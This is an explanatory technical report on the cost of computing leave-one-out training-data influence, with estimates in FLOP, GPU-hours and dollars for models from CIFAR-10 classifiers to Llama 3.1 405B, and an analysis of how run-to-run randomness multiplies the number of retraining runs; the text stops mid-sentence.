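# Why leave-one-out influence cannot be computed for large models and datasets

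## What leave-one-out influence is and what computing it requires

Leave-one-out influence measures how much a single piece of training data changes what a machine-learning model does. Computing it requires training the model on the full dataset, training it again from scratch without that item, and comparing the two results. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s for small regression problems. It is now part of training data attribution, a field that tries to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Researchers in this field often treat leave-one-out influence as what faster methods should approximate, and almost as often note that nobody can calculate it for a large model.

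### The definition

A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small image classifier may have a few thousand parameters, while a large language model has billions. Training starts from initial values, usually random, and changes the parameters in many small steps so that the model's outputs fit the training data better. A training run is this whole process, from initial values to finished model.

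The loss measures how well the model fits the data. It is lower when the model's output is closer to the right answer. For a language model, the data are texts split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next.

A training item is whatever unit one decides to remove: an image, a sequence of tokens, a document. The number of items is n, and it depends on how finely one cuts the data, since any collection of text holds fewer documents than paragraphs. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, list units that run from a single token up to a whole domain of data, though most research uses the individual sample. The query is the test input on which one assesses the item's effect. With these terms the leave-one-out influence of item i on query q is

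LOO(i, q) = L(q; θ₋ᵢ) − L(q; θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters after training on all n items, θ₋ᵢ for the parameters after training on all but item i, and L for the loss on the query. The standard survey of the subject, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), uses the same formula. If the loss on a query is 2.30 with the item in the training set and 2.34 without it, the influence is 0.04, so the item helped. A negative score means the model does better on the query without the item, as can happen with a mislabelled photograph.

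The meaning of θ is slightly ambiguous. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on attribution, defines it as the set of parameters with the lowest possible training loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd define it as the parameters that the training procedure produces after a fixed number of steps. For simple models, the two definitions give the same parameters, or nearly the same. But neural networks rarely reach a minimum in training, as *Under the Influence* (2026) points out, so only the second definition describes the networks people actually use.

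When the training procedure is fixed and free of randomness, leave-one-out influence "cannot be computed" only in the sense that computing it can take too many resources. The calculation is routine, and the work grows in proportion to n. Hammoudeh and Lowd mention that finding one item's exact effect in a multilayer network can be NP-complete, which means no one knows an efficient general method, but their remark rests on a result about the search for the best possible parameters.

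### Why people want the scores

One reason to compute influence is to debug a model. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to train a model to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Three of the 24 children under ten had been readmitted. Before training, Koh and Liang deliberately skewed the data by deleting 20 of the other children, which left three readmissions among four children. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Its parameters did little to reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 patient features had larger weights than the one marking a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one misjudged child, the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

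Koh and Liang also flipped the labels on a tenth of the 4,147 emails used to train a spam filter. Checking the emails in order of their influence repaired the data with fewer inspections than checking them at random or by highest loss. In both cases they estimated the influence scores without retraining.

Deng and colleagues add newer uses of influence scores for generative models: finding the source of a fact in a model's output, dealing with copyright, and supporting a data economy, in which scores could help set payments to data owners. A scheme that pays every owner needs a score for every item, whereas someone looking for the cause of one error needs only the few items at the top of the list.

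### The direct procedure

The formula translates into a recipe that requires no mathematics beyond subtraction.

1. Fix the dataset, the design of the model, the training settings and the seed, which is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the data.
2. Train on all n items and record the loss on the query.
3. Take out item 1, go back to the starting weights, train to the end again and record the loss on the same query.
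4. Subtract the loss in step 2 from the loss in step 3. The difference is the influence of item 1.
5. Put item 1 back, take out item 2 and repeat, until every item has had its turn.

With three items A, B and C, this means training on ABC, BC, AC and AB, which is four runs for three scores. With n items it means n + 1 runs, one on the full dataset as the common baseline and one for each removal. None of the removal runs can replace another, because each gives the loss for a different dataset. One also cannot simply subtract an item from a finished model, because once the item has changed the parameters, every later step starts from slightly different values, and the item's effect spreads through the rest of the run.

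The training runs do not depend on each other, so anyone with enough machines can do them at the same time. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a tradeoff between storage and retraining. Discarding each model after measuring the loss takes almost no storage, but every new query then requires retraining all the models. If the models are kept, a new query only has to be run through each one once. Keeping them means storing as many numbers as the number of training items times the number of parameters. For a classifier with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, that is about 431 million numbers, which fit on a memory stick. For a model with a billion parameters and a billion training items, it is a billion billion numbers.

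Leave-one-out requires far fewer training runs than the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages an item's effect over every possible subset of the other items and can require up to 2^n runs for n items. For 20 items, leave-one-out takes 21 runs, while the Shapley value can take more than a million. But because leave-one-out removes only one item at a time, it can miss influence that items share. If a dataset contains two copies of the same document, removing either one changes little because the other remains, so both may score near zero even when the model depends heavily on their content. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the influence of a coherent group often exceeds the sum of its members' individual scores.

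### The cost identity

Everything above reduces to one multiplication:

total cost ≈ n × R × C

C is the compute needed for one training run. R is the number of runs on the same data, each with a different seed. Averaging these runs reduces random variation, which can otherwise hide the effect of a single item. The first factor is strictly n + 1, but the extra 1 is negligible for a large dataset.

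*LoRIF* (2026), a paper on fast attribution methods, reports a small experiment that illustrates all three factors. The experiment used GPT2-small, a language model that is tiny by current standards, and a training set of 1,024 sequences, from which 50 were chosen at random for removal. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on the full data and 50 models with one sequence missing, which makes 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs. It measured the effects on 487 queries, which required no additional training. Scoring all 1,024 sequences with the same number of seeds would have taken 51,250 runs.

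The next section gives figures for C and n, and the one after it gives figures for R. The report then converts the product of all three into energy. Later sections cover the special models for which the factor n can be removed without loss of accuracy, the estimates that reduce n × R or replace retraining altogether, and the choices of the companies that can best afford a large C.

### From the jackknife to neural networks

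Maurice Quenouille introduced the method of leaving out one observation at a time in 1949 to reduce the bias of a statistical estimate, and refined it in 1956. John Tukey extended it in 1958 and named it the jackknife because, like a pocketknife, it is adequate for many jobs. The jackknife omits one observation, recomputes the estimate from the rest, repeats this for every other observation, and combines the results to correct for bias or to measure how much the estimate is likely to vary. It uses the effect of each individual observation only as an intermediate step.

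Omitting an observation is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel (1972) instead reduced the weight by a vanishingly small amount and calculated how fast the estimate changed, which requires taking a derivative but not recomputing the estimate. Influence functions, the best-known estimates of leave-one-out influence in machine learning, apply the same step to a model's training loss.

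In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) measured the influence of a single data point by deleting it, fitting the regression again and calculating how far the coefficients moved. One example used annual employment figures from 1947 to 1962. The year that fitted the regression worst, by the measure statisticians then favoured, was 1956, yet deleting it hardly changed the coefficients. The most influential year was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War. How badly a point fits is therefore not a reliable guide to its influence.

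Cook already conceded in the paper that the computations "necessary for the determination of n + 1 regressions" might seem to outweigh any benefit of the measure. Sixteen years of data meant seventeen small regressions, but Cook then showed that in this kind of model a single fit gives the results of every deletion. Cook and Weisberg developed the approach, which they called case deletion, at book length in *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Hammoudeh and Lowd date leave-one-out influence to that book, although both the deletion and the count of n + 1 appear in Cook's paper from five years earlier.

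Leave-one-out cross-validation requires the same n reduced models as leave-one-out influence but uses them differently. It tests each model on the item left out of that model's training data and averages the n errors to estimate how well the method predicts new data. To compute influence, one tests all the models on the same query and keeps the n results separate. When the query is the omitted item itself, the loss after removal is the cross-validation error for that item. Subtracting the full model's loss on the item gives the item's influence on itself, which some researchers use as a measure of memorisation.

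Estimating a model's average error can take only ten training runs, each leaving out a different tenth of the data. These runs can't isolate the influence of a single item, because removing a tenth of the data mixes the effects of thousands of items.

Koh and Liang brought the question to modern machine learning in 2017, and they checked their estimates against real retraining. In their main test, they trained a simple logistic regression classifier with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They picked one test image that the model had misclassified, estimated the influence of every training image on it, and took the 500 with the largest estimates. Then they retrained the model 500 times, each time leaving out a different one of those images. The predicted changes in loss on the test image closely matched the actual changes, and they report that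 the pattern held for other test images.

The test covered 500 removals, less than one per cent of the 55,000 that a full calculation requires. Koh and Liang also chose the images using the estimates they were testing, so they would have missed an image with a large true effect but a small estimated one. *LoRIF* avoids this problem by drawing at random.

For a neural network, they reduced the computation further by using a tenth of the training images and a network of only 2,616 parameters because, they explain, repeated retraining required a lot of computation. They removed 100 images one at a time, and after each removal they continued training from the finished weights for 30,000 steps instead of repeating the original 500,000-step run. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, but the "actual" changes came from this shortened training and only approximated leave-one-out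 influence as defined above.

### The claim that the full calculation is infeasible

Five years later, Hammoudeh and Lowd described such difficulties as a general problem. They write that no one outside industry has the resources to train some leading models even once, and that for the largest companies "it is impractical to train (n + 1) such models" on modern datasets. They add that one cannot ignore the effect of so much computing on the climate, and that random variation between runs further raises the number of models needed. Later papers agree, with *Under the Influence*, from November 2026, calling one retraining per training item infeasible at the scale of large language models, and *STRIDE* calling exact retraining prohibitive.

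Hammoudeh and Lowd give no figures for n or C, and their claim combines two statements that need separate evidence. The first, that a single run costs too much for a university, is about C. The second, that n + 1 runs cost too much for the richest company, is about the product (n + 1)C, and it can be false when C is small. If fitting a digit classifier once took a minute, all 55,001 runs would take one computer 38 days, or forty computers about one day. If each run took a month, 55,001 runs done one after another would take more than 4,500 years.

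## The compute bill: one training run multiplied by the number of items

Researchers measure C in arithmetic operations rather than time, because a month on ten thousand chips is far more work than a month on one. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. For a language model, a short rule gives the FLOP in a training run from the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens the model processes during training, D, both of which developers often publish.

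C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) made the rule widely known. The rule is accurate enough here, because an error of a factor of two would not change the conclusion.

### Where the six comes from

Nearly all the parameters of a language model are weights in large matrices. A layer with weight matrix W turns input numbers x into output numbers y = Wx by multiplying each weight by one input number and adding the product to a running total. That is two operations per weight for every token, so running one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP).

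A backward pass then computes how to change the weights, starting from the loss and moving through the layers in reverse order. At each layer it already has g, the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's outputs, and it uses g in two products. Multiplying g by the transpose of W gives the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's inputs, which the next layer down needs. Multiplying g by x gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, which is used to update W. Each product takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the backward pass takes 4N operations per token. Adding the 2N of the forward pass gives 6N per token.

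The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens within a text, which takes a lot of compute when texts are very long. It also leaves out weight updates, which happen only once per batch, and a batch may hold millions of tokens.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so N should count only the parameters that a token uses. DeepSeek's V3 model, released at the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting every parameter would give eighteen times as much.

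The factor of six also shrinks when most of the weights stay frozen. LoRA, a popular way to adapt a trained model, leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains small additional ones. The backward pass still goes through the frozen layers, but it can skip the multiplication used to update their weights, so training takes roughly 4 × N × D operations.

### One run in FLOP, hours and dollars

Apertus-70B, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers gives an estimated training compute of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's published figure.

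To turn FLOP into money one needs the speed of a chip, the share of that speed that training achieves in practice, and the price of an hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. For Nvidia's H800, the assumed price is $1.50 to $3.00 per hour, and the assumed peak speed, which is the same as that of the better-known H100, is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Ordinary training is assumed to achieve 15 to 35 per cent of this peak. At 25 per cent, the middle of this range, one GPU-hour yields about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP. The calculations below use this rate unless they start from a measured time.

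Apertus-70B would then take about 7 million GPU-hours, or $11 million to $21 million, and Llama 3.1 405B would take 43 million GPU-hours, or $64 million to $128 million. Meta reported 31 million H100 hours for the Llama model, which corresponds to a utilisation of about 35 per cent, the top of Denain and Wu's range.

The largest training run known to the research institute Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to a summary of the institute's findings. By the same formula, the run would cost between $0.8 billion and $1.7 billion at rental prices. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* includes a chart of Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Those estimates spread the purchase price of the chips over their working life and add the cost of energy, which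 gives a lower total than rental prices do. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and larger runs have probably taken place since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold.

The formula is less reliable for the newest models because a growing share of their compute goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Generating text keeps chips less busy than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for this stage in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. That difference would matter a good deal to someone budgeting for one run.

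These prices cover only the final run, which is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final runs of the models it released in 2024, roughly a tenth of its spending on research and development compute. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Computing leave-one-out influence doesn't require repeating that work, because the training recipe already exists. Retraining without one document repeats only the final run, so C is the lowest reasonable estimate of what each repeat costs.

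Measuring the influence of a single web page on Llama 3.1 405B would take one extra training run, at around $100 million, if one pair of runs were enough to show it. A large company could afford that for one page, but the cost is multiplied by the number of documents to be measured.

### How many items a training set holds

Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens make 1.9 billion items if each item is a sequence of 8,192 tokens. They make 15.6 billion if each item is a document and the average document has 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words.

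That average is realistic for web text. Dolma, the Allen Institute for AI's open training corpus for language models, has about 3 trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents, or about 700 tokens per document. C4, an older corpus of filtered web pages, has 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents, or about 430 per document. At Dolma's average length, Llama's training data would contain 22 billion documents, so 15.6 billion is, if anything, low.

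Removing larger units of text would require fewer training runs. If the whole corpus consisted of books of 100,000 tokens, there would be 156 million of them. A large web crawl covers tens of millions of websites, and removing each of 50 million sites in turn would cost about 300 times less than removing each document, but still at least $3,000 trillion. Authors would be a natural unit for deciding whom to pay, but someone would first have to identify them. Most text on the web carries no reliable name, and one person's writing may be scattered over thousands of pages.

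For a model of this size, the calculation is feasible only with very coarse units. A corpus divided into twenty domains, such as code, encyclopedias and scientific papers, needs 21 runs. For Llama 3.1 405B, those runs would cost $1.3 billion to $2.7 billion, which a few companies could pay. The results may show that code as a whole improves the model's arithmetic, but not which programs do so. One cannot divide the domain's score among its documents either, because the influence of a group is not the sum of its members' influences.

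When the unit is a document, n and C are not independent, because both grow with the amount of text. If the average document has ℓ tokens and the model reads each document once, then n = D/ℓ, and the compute for the whole calculation at one run per item is

n × C ≈ (D/ℓ) × 6ND = 6ND²/ℓ

Doubling the number of parameters doubles the total compute, while doubling the amount of text quadruples it. This quadratic growth is easy to miss in the usual formula. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the compute as proportional to nT, where n is the number of training items and T is the number of training steps, and for simplicity they treat the compute per step as constant. T grows with n, because training on twice as many documents with the same batch size takes twice as many steps.

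### The total for a large model

Retraining Llama 3.1 405B once for each of 15.6 billion documents, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP per run, would take about 6 × 10^35 FLOP, or 6.7 × 10^17 GPU-hours. This would cost between $1 quintillion and $2 quintillion, roughly ten thousand times the world's annual economic output.

There aren't enough chips to rent for anyone to spend this sum, so money may be the wrong measure. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Suppose someone could rent a hundred data centres of that size, or 150 million H100-equivalents in total.

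Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second at its peak. Peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so an H100, which can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, can perform about twice as many on 8-bit ones. The hundred data centres would have a combined peak of about 3 × 10^23 8-bit operations per second. If they ran at this peak and did nothing else, the full calculation for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 63,000 years. With 16-bit numbers and 25 per cent utilisation, as in the price calculation, it would take about 500,000 years.

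The number of items is a far greater obstacle than the length of a single training run. If all the chips in Colossus 2 could work together on one job as efficiently as assumed here, that cluster alone could repeat the entire training of Llama 3.1 405B in a little over a day. Leave-one-out would still take more than 15 billion such days, because it needs a separate run for each item.

Exact retraining can reuse part of the full run. If the seed and data order are fixed and an empty slot replaces the missing document, the run without that document is identical to the full run up to that slot. One can therefore copy the model at that point and train only the remainder again. The share of the run skipped ranges from almost none for the earliest documents to almost all for the last, and averages half, which reduces 500,000 years to 250,000. Omitting the document itself saves only a thousand tokens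 out of 15.6 trillion. Reusing the earlier training gives an exact result if the model reads each document only once and the computation is fully repeatable.

Choosing a cheaper model reduces the total more. DeepSeek put the rental cost of training V3, which was competitive with much more expensive models, at $5.6 million. But its 14.8 trillion training tokens still make nearly 15 billion documents, and 15 billion runs at $5.6 million each would cost about $80,000 trillion. For that many runs to cost a billion dollars in total, each would have to cost less than seven cents.

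### Where brute force is already affordable

Some models of research interest cost only seven cents to a dollar per training run, which makes a complete leave-one-out calculation much more affordable. The table below gives the cost of a complete calculation for nine cases, from an image classifier that trains in seconds to one of the largest known training runs. It assumes one run per item, so the repeats needed to average out random variation would multiply the cost in every row.

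| Model and training data | One run | Items | GPU-hours for all items | Price for all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3.3 seconds | 50,000 | 46 | $70–140 |
| GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on 5,000 sequences | 23 seconds | 5,000 | 32 | $50–100 |
| 7 billion parameters, LoRA fine-tuning on 130 million tokens | 4 GPU-hours | 127,000 | 520,000 | $0.8–1.6 million |
| GPT-2 small from scratch, 1 billion tokens | 50 minutes | 1 million | 840,000 | $1.3–2.5 million |
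| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 135 GPU-hours | 20 million | 2.7 billion | $4–8 billion |
| 7 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 280,000 GPU-hours | 6 billion | 1.7 × 10^15 | $2,500–5,100 trillion |
| Apertus-70B | 7 million GPU-hours | 15 billion | 1.1 × 10^17 | $160,000–320,000 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43 million GPU-hours | 15.6 billion | 6.7 × 10^17 | $1–2 million trillion |
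| Grok 4, assuming 20 billion items | 560 million GPU-hours | 20 billion | 1.1 × 10^19 | $17–34 million trillion |

CIFAR-10, a long-standing benchmark for new methods, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a recipe for training a model to that accuracy in that time. Retraining once without each photograph would take 50,000 runs, or about 46 hours on one GPU, and renting the GPU would cost less than a textbook. Leave-one-out influence is therefore no longer too expensive to compute for this model, at least for one seed.

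Fine-tuning a small language model is about as cheap. The table assumes GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, trained for three epochs on 5,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The 6ND rule gives 23 seconds per run, but a real run would take longer because loading the model and data takes time and small models rarely use a chip's full capacity. If each run took two minutes, the whole calculation would still cost no more than $500.

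Researchers already retrain models of this kind hundreds of times to check faster methods. In *Bergson*, a paper on a software library for data attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. They retrained it 400 times, leaving out random groups of sequences because the standard test of an attribution method uses groups. Removing 5,000 sequences one at a time would have taken only about twelve times as many runs.

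The third row also comes from Quirke and colleagues, who wanted to trace where a model's knowledge of dangerous biology came from. They used LoRA to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens, split into about 127,000 sequences of 1,024. At 4ND, one run takes about four GPU-hours, though their own runs must have taken longer because they used slower 32-bit arithmetic. Retraining without each sequence in turn would cost about a million dollars, which is too much for most university groups but modest for an AI company. Instead, they tested their scores by retraining without the highest-ranked tenth of the tokens and comparing the result with a model retrained without a random tenth. For larger models, which "cannot be re-trained many times", their library offers a substitute test that requires no retraining.

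Computing leave-one-out influence takes about as much compute for fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters as for training a model with 124 million from scratch. Each run of the larger model takes five times as much compute, but its dataset has one-eighth as many items. Retraining once per item becomes feasible when the dataset is small, and a large model can have a small fine-tuning set.

Training GPT-2 small from scratch could be cheaper than the table suggests. Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest, compete to train a model of this size to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. By late 2025 they needed less than three minutes. That is 0.4 GPU-hours instead of 0.84, which would bring the cost of a million removals to between roughly $0.6 million and $1.2 million.

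Beyond this point the price rises very steeply. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a developer with a fixed compute budget gets the lowest loss by using about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N and ℓ = 1,000 into the formula for the total gives

6N × (20N)² ÷ 1,000 = 2.4 × N³

The cost of the full calculation therefore grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a tenfold larger model costs a thousand times more. At the prices above, a million dollars pays for the calculation on a model with 50 to 60 million parameters, a billion dollars on one with 500 to 600 million, and a trillion dollars on one with 5 to 6 billion.

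The largest model anyone could afford to do this for today has around a billion parameters. The fifth row's cost of $4 billion to $8 billion is enormous for an experiment, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. The model in the sixth row is only seven times larger, but the computation is more than half a million times as expensive. Most of that increase comes from the training text. Developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run once trained, and this one was trained on 300 times as much text as the model in the fifth row. The cost grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the extra text alone multiplies it by 90,000.

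Hammoudeh and Lowd are therefore right that even the biggest companies cannot train n + 1 of the "state-of-the-art models" they had in mind, and no plausible correction to the compute estimate would change that. But a researcher can compute true leave-one-out scores for a small classifier or a fine-tuned small model, and, for about a million dollars, for a language model that writes passable English.

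### Whether cheaper hardware will close the gap

Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, so an obvious response to these figures is to wait. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year after inflation since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Training costs also include servers, buildings and power, but we can suppose that the whole cost falls at the same rate.

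Better hardware would gradually make the calculation for a fixed model cheaper. If the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps growing by 49 per cent a year, the cost for the model with a billion parameters would fall from between $4 billion and $8 billion to $100 million in about ten years. The full calculation for Llama 3.1 405B would have to become at least a billion times cheaper to cost $1 billion, which would take a little over fifty years. Few people would rely on a hardware trend for that long, and by then the model would be mainly of historical interest.

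*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better training methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Together with cheaper chips, this would cut the cost of training a model of Llama's quality to about a quarter each year, and shorten the wait from fifty years to about fifteen. The paper's data end in 2023, and progress may have sped up since.

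This trend is of limited use here because leave-one-out influence belongs to a particular training procedure. If someone trains an equally good model with a new architecture and a third of the compute, the scores describe the new model, and a document that mattered to the old one may matter less to the new one. To learn what a document did to Llama 3.1 405B, one has to train Llama 3.1 405B again. Only gains that perform the same computation faster carry over, such as higher utilisation, and going from 25 per cent of peak speed to an unattainable 100 per cent would make the run four times faster. Arithmetic with fewer bits is a doubtful case. Denain and Wu use a peak speed about 50 per cent higher for a model trained with 8-bit numbers, but coarser rounding also changes the run.

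For the newest models, waiting makes matters worse. If developers follow Hoffmann and colleagues and divide additional compute evenly between parameters and tokens, both grow as the square root of C. The number of documents then also grows as the square root of C, and the total grows as

n × C ∝ C^0.5 × C = C^1.5

If the number of training items grows with the square root of training compute, a training run ten times larger makes the full calculation about 32 times larger. Training compute is now growing fivefold a year, so the compute for a full calculation on the newest model rises about elevenfold a year. Falling prices offset only a little of this, so the cost in dollars rises more than sevenfold a year. The supply of chips doesn't keep up either. According to Epoch AI, the world's computing capacity grew by a factor of only 2.6 in a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute of leading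 models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which under the same assumption makes the full calculation about a million times larger.

Actual models do not follow the square-root rule closely. Llama 3.1 405B took six times the compute of Apertus-70B but trained on almost the same number of tokens, so the full calculation for Llama needs only about six times as much compute. This pattern may become more common if developers run out of new text and put additional compute into larger models, repeated passes over the same documents or reinforcement learning. The number of documents would then stop growing, and the total would rise in proportion to C. If all additional compute went into new text instead, the total would rise as C², so the exponent of 1.5 is midway between the two extremes.

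Even at the lower extreme, C grows fivefold a year, while the amount of compute a dollar buys grows by only 49 per cent. The full calculation on the newest model would become cheaper each year only if the compute used in frontier training runs grew by less than 49 per cent a year with the number of documents fixed, or by less than about 30 per cent a year under the square-root rule.

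## How random variation between runs multiplies the cost

The estimates in the previous section assume one run per item. But training the same model twice on the same data usually gives two slightly different models, with different losses on the same query. When that difference is larger than the effect of a document, retraining once without the document gives almost no information about its effect. The number of repeats needed, R, can then be larger than the number of items.

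### Why two runs on the same data differ

Most of the variation comes from the random choices that the seed fixes. A different seed changes the starting weights, which examples share a batch, and when each example is used in training. Many training runs also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step.

Even two runs with the same seed can differ, because computers round, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, since 1004 rounds down both times, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from one run to the next. Programmers can force a fixed order, but this often slows the computation.

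Rounding errors are tiny, but training can make them grow. Suppose two runs have nearly the same weights, and d is the difference between them along one direction. Each training step moves the weights against the slope of the loss by an amount proportional to the learning rate, η. After the step the difference is approximately

d_new ≈ (1 − ηh) × d

Here h is the curvature of the loss, or how fast its slope changes in that direction. In a bowl-shaped region h is positive, and the runs move closer together as long as the steps are not too large. The runs move apart where h is negative, as on a ridge or a saddle, where the loss curves downward in some direction. If the difference between runs grew by one per cent per step, 2,000 steps would multiply it by more than 400 million, turning an error in the eighth decimal place into a difference larger than most weights. In real runs the difference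 alternately grows and shrinks, and its growth levels off once the two models have little in common.

Removing a training item is a small disturbance of the same kind as a rounding error. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) approximate its effect with the same recursion, in which the removal changes one step and every later step multiplies that change by its own factor. Training can therefore amplify both the removal and a rounding error, and nobody can tell from the two finished models alone which one caused the difference.

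### Why a single item has so little effect

Training lowers the average loss over n items, so each item accounts for 1/n of what the model is trying to fit. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the effect of a removal on the final weights as

θ₋ᵢ ≈ θ + r/n

where r, the response, measures how strongly the weights react when the item counts for slightly less. If r stays about the same size as the dataset grows, doubling the number of items halves the effect of each.

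Near-duplicates weaken the effect further. In the formula that Wang and colleagues derive, every later item with a similar gradient reduces the influence of an earlier one. In their example, an early text about quantum computing loses most of its influence on the final model if many similar texts follow, but keeps its influence if there are only a few.

### Expected and trajectory-specific influence

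Once training is random, many different models can result with the item and without it, and one has to decide which pair to compare.

Trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence measures an item's effect in one particular training run. It compares two complete runs with the same seed and the same batches, except that one run omits the item from the batch in which it appears. Hara and colleagues introduced this quantity in 2019 as "SGD-influence", and Wang and colleagues gave it its present name.

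Expected leave-one-out influence is the average of that difference over all seeds:

expected LOO(i, q) = average over s of [L(q; θ₋ᵢ,ₛ) − L(q; θₛ)]

where s is the seed. It describes what the item tends to do when someone trains this kind of model on this dataset.

An item's influence can differ a good deal between runs, because it depends on when the model happened to see the item. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on one per cent of a large text collection called the Pile, and estimated the influence of each batch. Influence was high for a very short time at the start, low for a long stretch after that, and then rose gradually towards the end. They also found that choosing good data only during the first four per cent of training gave about half the benefit of choosing it throughout, so the early peak is probably real. If a company paid authors by trajectory-specific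 influence, meaning influence in one particular run, part of each payment would depend on how the data had been shuffled.

When the computation is fully repeatable, one removal run per item gives the exact trajectory-specific influence for a given seed, so R is 1. Expected influence is an average over many possible runs, so the number of runs needed to estimate it depends on how much the results vary between runs.

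### How many repeats are needed

Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss on a query between runs with different seeds, and let δ be the expected influence one hopes to detect. Someone trains R models on the full data and R models without the item, all with independent seeds. The average of R losses has a variance of σ²/R. Subtracting one average from the other adds the two variances, so the difference has a variance of 2σ²/R and a standard error of σ√(2/R). For the effect to equal z standard errors, we need

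δ = zσ√(2/R), which gives R ≈ 2z²σ²/δ²

Suppose the loss varies by σ = 0.01 between runs, the item changes it by δ = 0.0001, and we require z = 2, the usual minimum for calling an effect real. Then R is 2 × 4 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.00000001, or 80,000 runs in each condition. These values are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. An item with an influence of 0.04, like the one in the first section's example, would be detectable after a single pair of runs.

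The full calculation for the CIFAR-10 classifier in the previous section cost no more than a textbook. Repeating it 80,000 times would cost between $5 million and $11 million. Measuring the influence of one web page on Llama 3.1 405B would take 160,000 training runs and cost between $10 trillion and $20 trillion.

The formula understates the number of runs needed to detect an effect reliably. An effect of exactly two standard errors will fall short of the threshold half the time, because the measured difference is equally likely to be above or below the true value. Detecting it four times out of five requires z of about 2.8, or 157,000 runs per condition. Testing many items requires even more runs. Among a million items with no effect, a threshold of two standard errors would flag about 45,000. Reducing that to about one false alarm requires z of about 4.9, and six times as many runs as z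 of 2.

All items share the same baseline runs, so with a large dataset it is practical to repeat the baseline enough times to measure it very precisely. This removes the baseline's share of the error and halves the repeats needed for each removal, from 80,000 to about 40,000. Training on random subsets, which a later section covers, reduces the number of runs much more because each run provides information about many items.

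Hammoudeh and Lowd write that estimating one item's influence to within σ takes at least on the order of 1/σ² models, and estimating it for all n items takes n/σ². Their σ is the wanted precision, whereas σ here is the variation between runs, so confusing the two would suggest that noisier training needs fewer runs. If ε is the wanted precision, the standard error above gives R = 2σ²/ε², which is their rule for one item with the amount of noise written out. Setting ε = δ/z gives the earlier formula for R.

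### What happens as the dataset grows

If the effect of an item shrinks as 1/n, we can write δ = k/n for some constant k. The number of repeats is then 2z²σ²n²/k², and the full calculation costs

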